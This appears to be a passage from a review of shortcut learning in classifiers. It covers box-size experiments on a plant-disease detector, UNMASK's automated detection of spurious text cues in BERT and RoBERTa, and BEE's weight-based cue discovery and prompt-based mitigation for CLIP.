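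To test whether box size was responsible, Wang changed the training annotations in four ways and retrained the detector each time. The first version shrank each mosaic box to the central quarter of its area, and the second deleted the mosaic class. The third shrank the grey mould boxes in the same way as the first. The fourth replaced all the small black rot boxes in an image with one large box around them. The table gives the number of false boxes on the other plants. The total for the unaltered annotations is lower than 12,221 because Wang loaded the photographs at a lower resolution for this comparison.

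| Change to the annotations | Mosaic virus | Other diseases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 3,797 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic boxes shrunk | 1,805 | 4,166 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic class deleted | 0 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
| Grey mould boxes shrunk | About 2,990 | About 970 | 3,956 |
| Black rot boxes enlarged | 3,718 | 3,714 | 7,432 |

Shrinking the mosaic boxes cut false detections of mosaic virus by 66%. Deleting the class eliminated them, but false detections of the other diseases rose by 86%, mostly as grey mould and downy mildew. The detector still had almost no healthy plants to learn from, so many of the unfamiliar leaves ended up in the remaining classes. (Deleting the class also removed about a tenth of the training photographs, which makes this result harder to interpret.)

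Wang concludes, mainly from the black rot test, that box size affects how strong the shortcut is but doesn't cause it. Wang enlarged the black rot boxes until they were nearly as large as the mosaic ones, and they were about as rare. If large boxes were enough to cause the shortcut, the detector should have labelled many unfamiliar leaves black rot. It labelled none that way, and half of all the false boxes were still labelled mosaic virus.

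Box size doesn't fully explain the problem with mosaic virus either. Even with smaller boxes, mosaic virus's share of the false detections was about six times its share of the training boxes. The size of the green region had almost no correlation with the predictions, which counts against Wang's initial suspicion that the detector responded to any large green region. Wang also suggests, but didn't test, that mosaic photographs may look more like the other crops.

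Shrinking the boxes also lowered average precision on real mosaic virus from 0.76 to 0.46. Wang accepts that smaller boxes may be harder to predict, but argues that this can't explain the drop in false detections on other plants. It might explain part of the drop, because Wang counted only boxes above a fixed confidence threshold, and a detector that had become less confident about mosaic virus in general would draw fewer such boxes everywhere. Comparing the detectors at thresholds where they find the same share of real cases would help settle this.

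Wang trained only once on each altered version of the examples and used a single dataset. Five repeats of the original training show how much average precision varies by chance, but not how much the number of false detections does. The 66% drop is probably too large to be noise, but it's less clear whether the 31% drop in false mosaic detections after the change to black rot is a real effect. Wang also didn't test adding healthy plants to the training set, which seems the most obvious remedy given how few it has.

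### Finding the cue first

Most of these changes require a team to know what the cue is. *UNMASK* describes an automated way to find cues in text. A language model generates a list of surface patterns from training examples shown without their labels. Each pattern is written as a short automated test, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method runs every test on the training set and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. In MNLI, for example, "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction.

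The program then checks whether a trained classifier relies on the pattern. It begins with examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts the usual label unusually often for these, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. For each text, the effect is

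p(usual label | edited text) − p(usual label | original text)

A clearly negative average is evidence that the classifier relied on the pattern.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested in MNLI, and RoBERTa, a similar language model, relied on six. The repair uses the confirmed patterns to define groups in the original data, balances the groups, and retrains the classifier on that data rather than on the edited texts. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts in this task. On CivilComments, the repair matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining with human group labels. In a sentiment task, the check found no patterns that the classifier relied on, and balancing the data on the unused patterns didn't help.

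These results are encouraging, but the check may attribute one pattern's effect to another, because the language model normally removes suspicious patterns together when a text contains several.

The method is also less suited to collections in which a cue matches the label perfectly. If a pattern occurs in every positive and no negative, no example has the pattern and a different label, so the first check is impossible. An optional filter discards patterns that occur in nearly all examples of a label, because they may be part of the label's definition. With this filter on, the program could discard a cue as common as the agency's name in Verma's news corpus.

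Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid the need for exceptions by inspecting the classifier's weights. Their method, BEE, puts a linear classifier on top of a model such as CLIP, with one list of weights for each class. BEE sets each list to the model's representation of the class's name, then trains it on the images. If training moves the weights for "fire truck" towards the representation of "firemen", the classifier has probably learned to treat firemen as evidence of a fire truck.

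The candidate phrases come from automatic captions of the training images. A language model and a database of related words remove any that refer to the classes themselves. BEE then scores each remaining phrase c for class k:

w_k · M(c) − min over classes j of [ w_j · M(c) ]

Here w_k is the list of trained weights for class k, M(c) is the phrase's representation, and the dot product measures how strongly the phrase counts towards the class. A phrase scores high if it favours this class much more than the class it favours least. A second score, −w_k · M(c), picks out phrases that count against a class, so it could help find shortcuts that depend on the absence of something.

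To test the link between firemen and fire trucks, Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures from each of two prompts. With the prompt "a photo of a peafowl", the classifier recognised the bird every time. With "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the bird in 5.3% of pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". However, the second prompt may also have led the generator to draw the peafowl smaller or to add a fire truck in the background. Pasting firemen into the original pictures would be a cleaner test.

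BEE can only find cues that the captions mention. A caption might mention firemen or water, but probably not compression or the sharpness of a scanner. For acquisition artefacts like these, it would be better to record each example's source and test whether a classifier can predict it.

A team that can't change the training data or the model may still be able to change how it uses the model. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Păduraru and colleagues added descriptions that combined each class with the cues BEE had found, then scored each class by its best-matching description. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% on Waterbirds but hardly changed on CelebA. With a text model on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.1% to 53.2%, but average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 71.0%.
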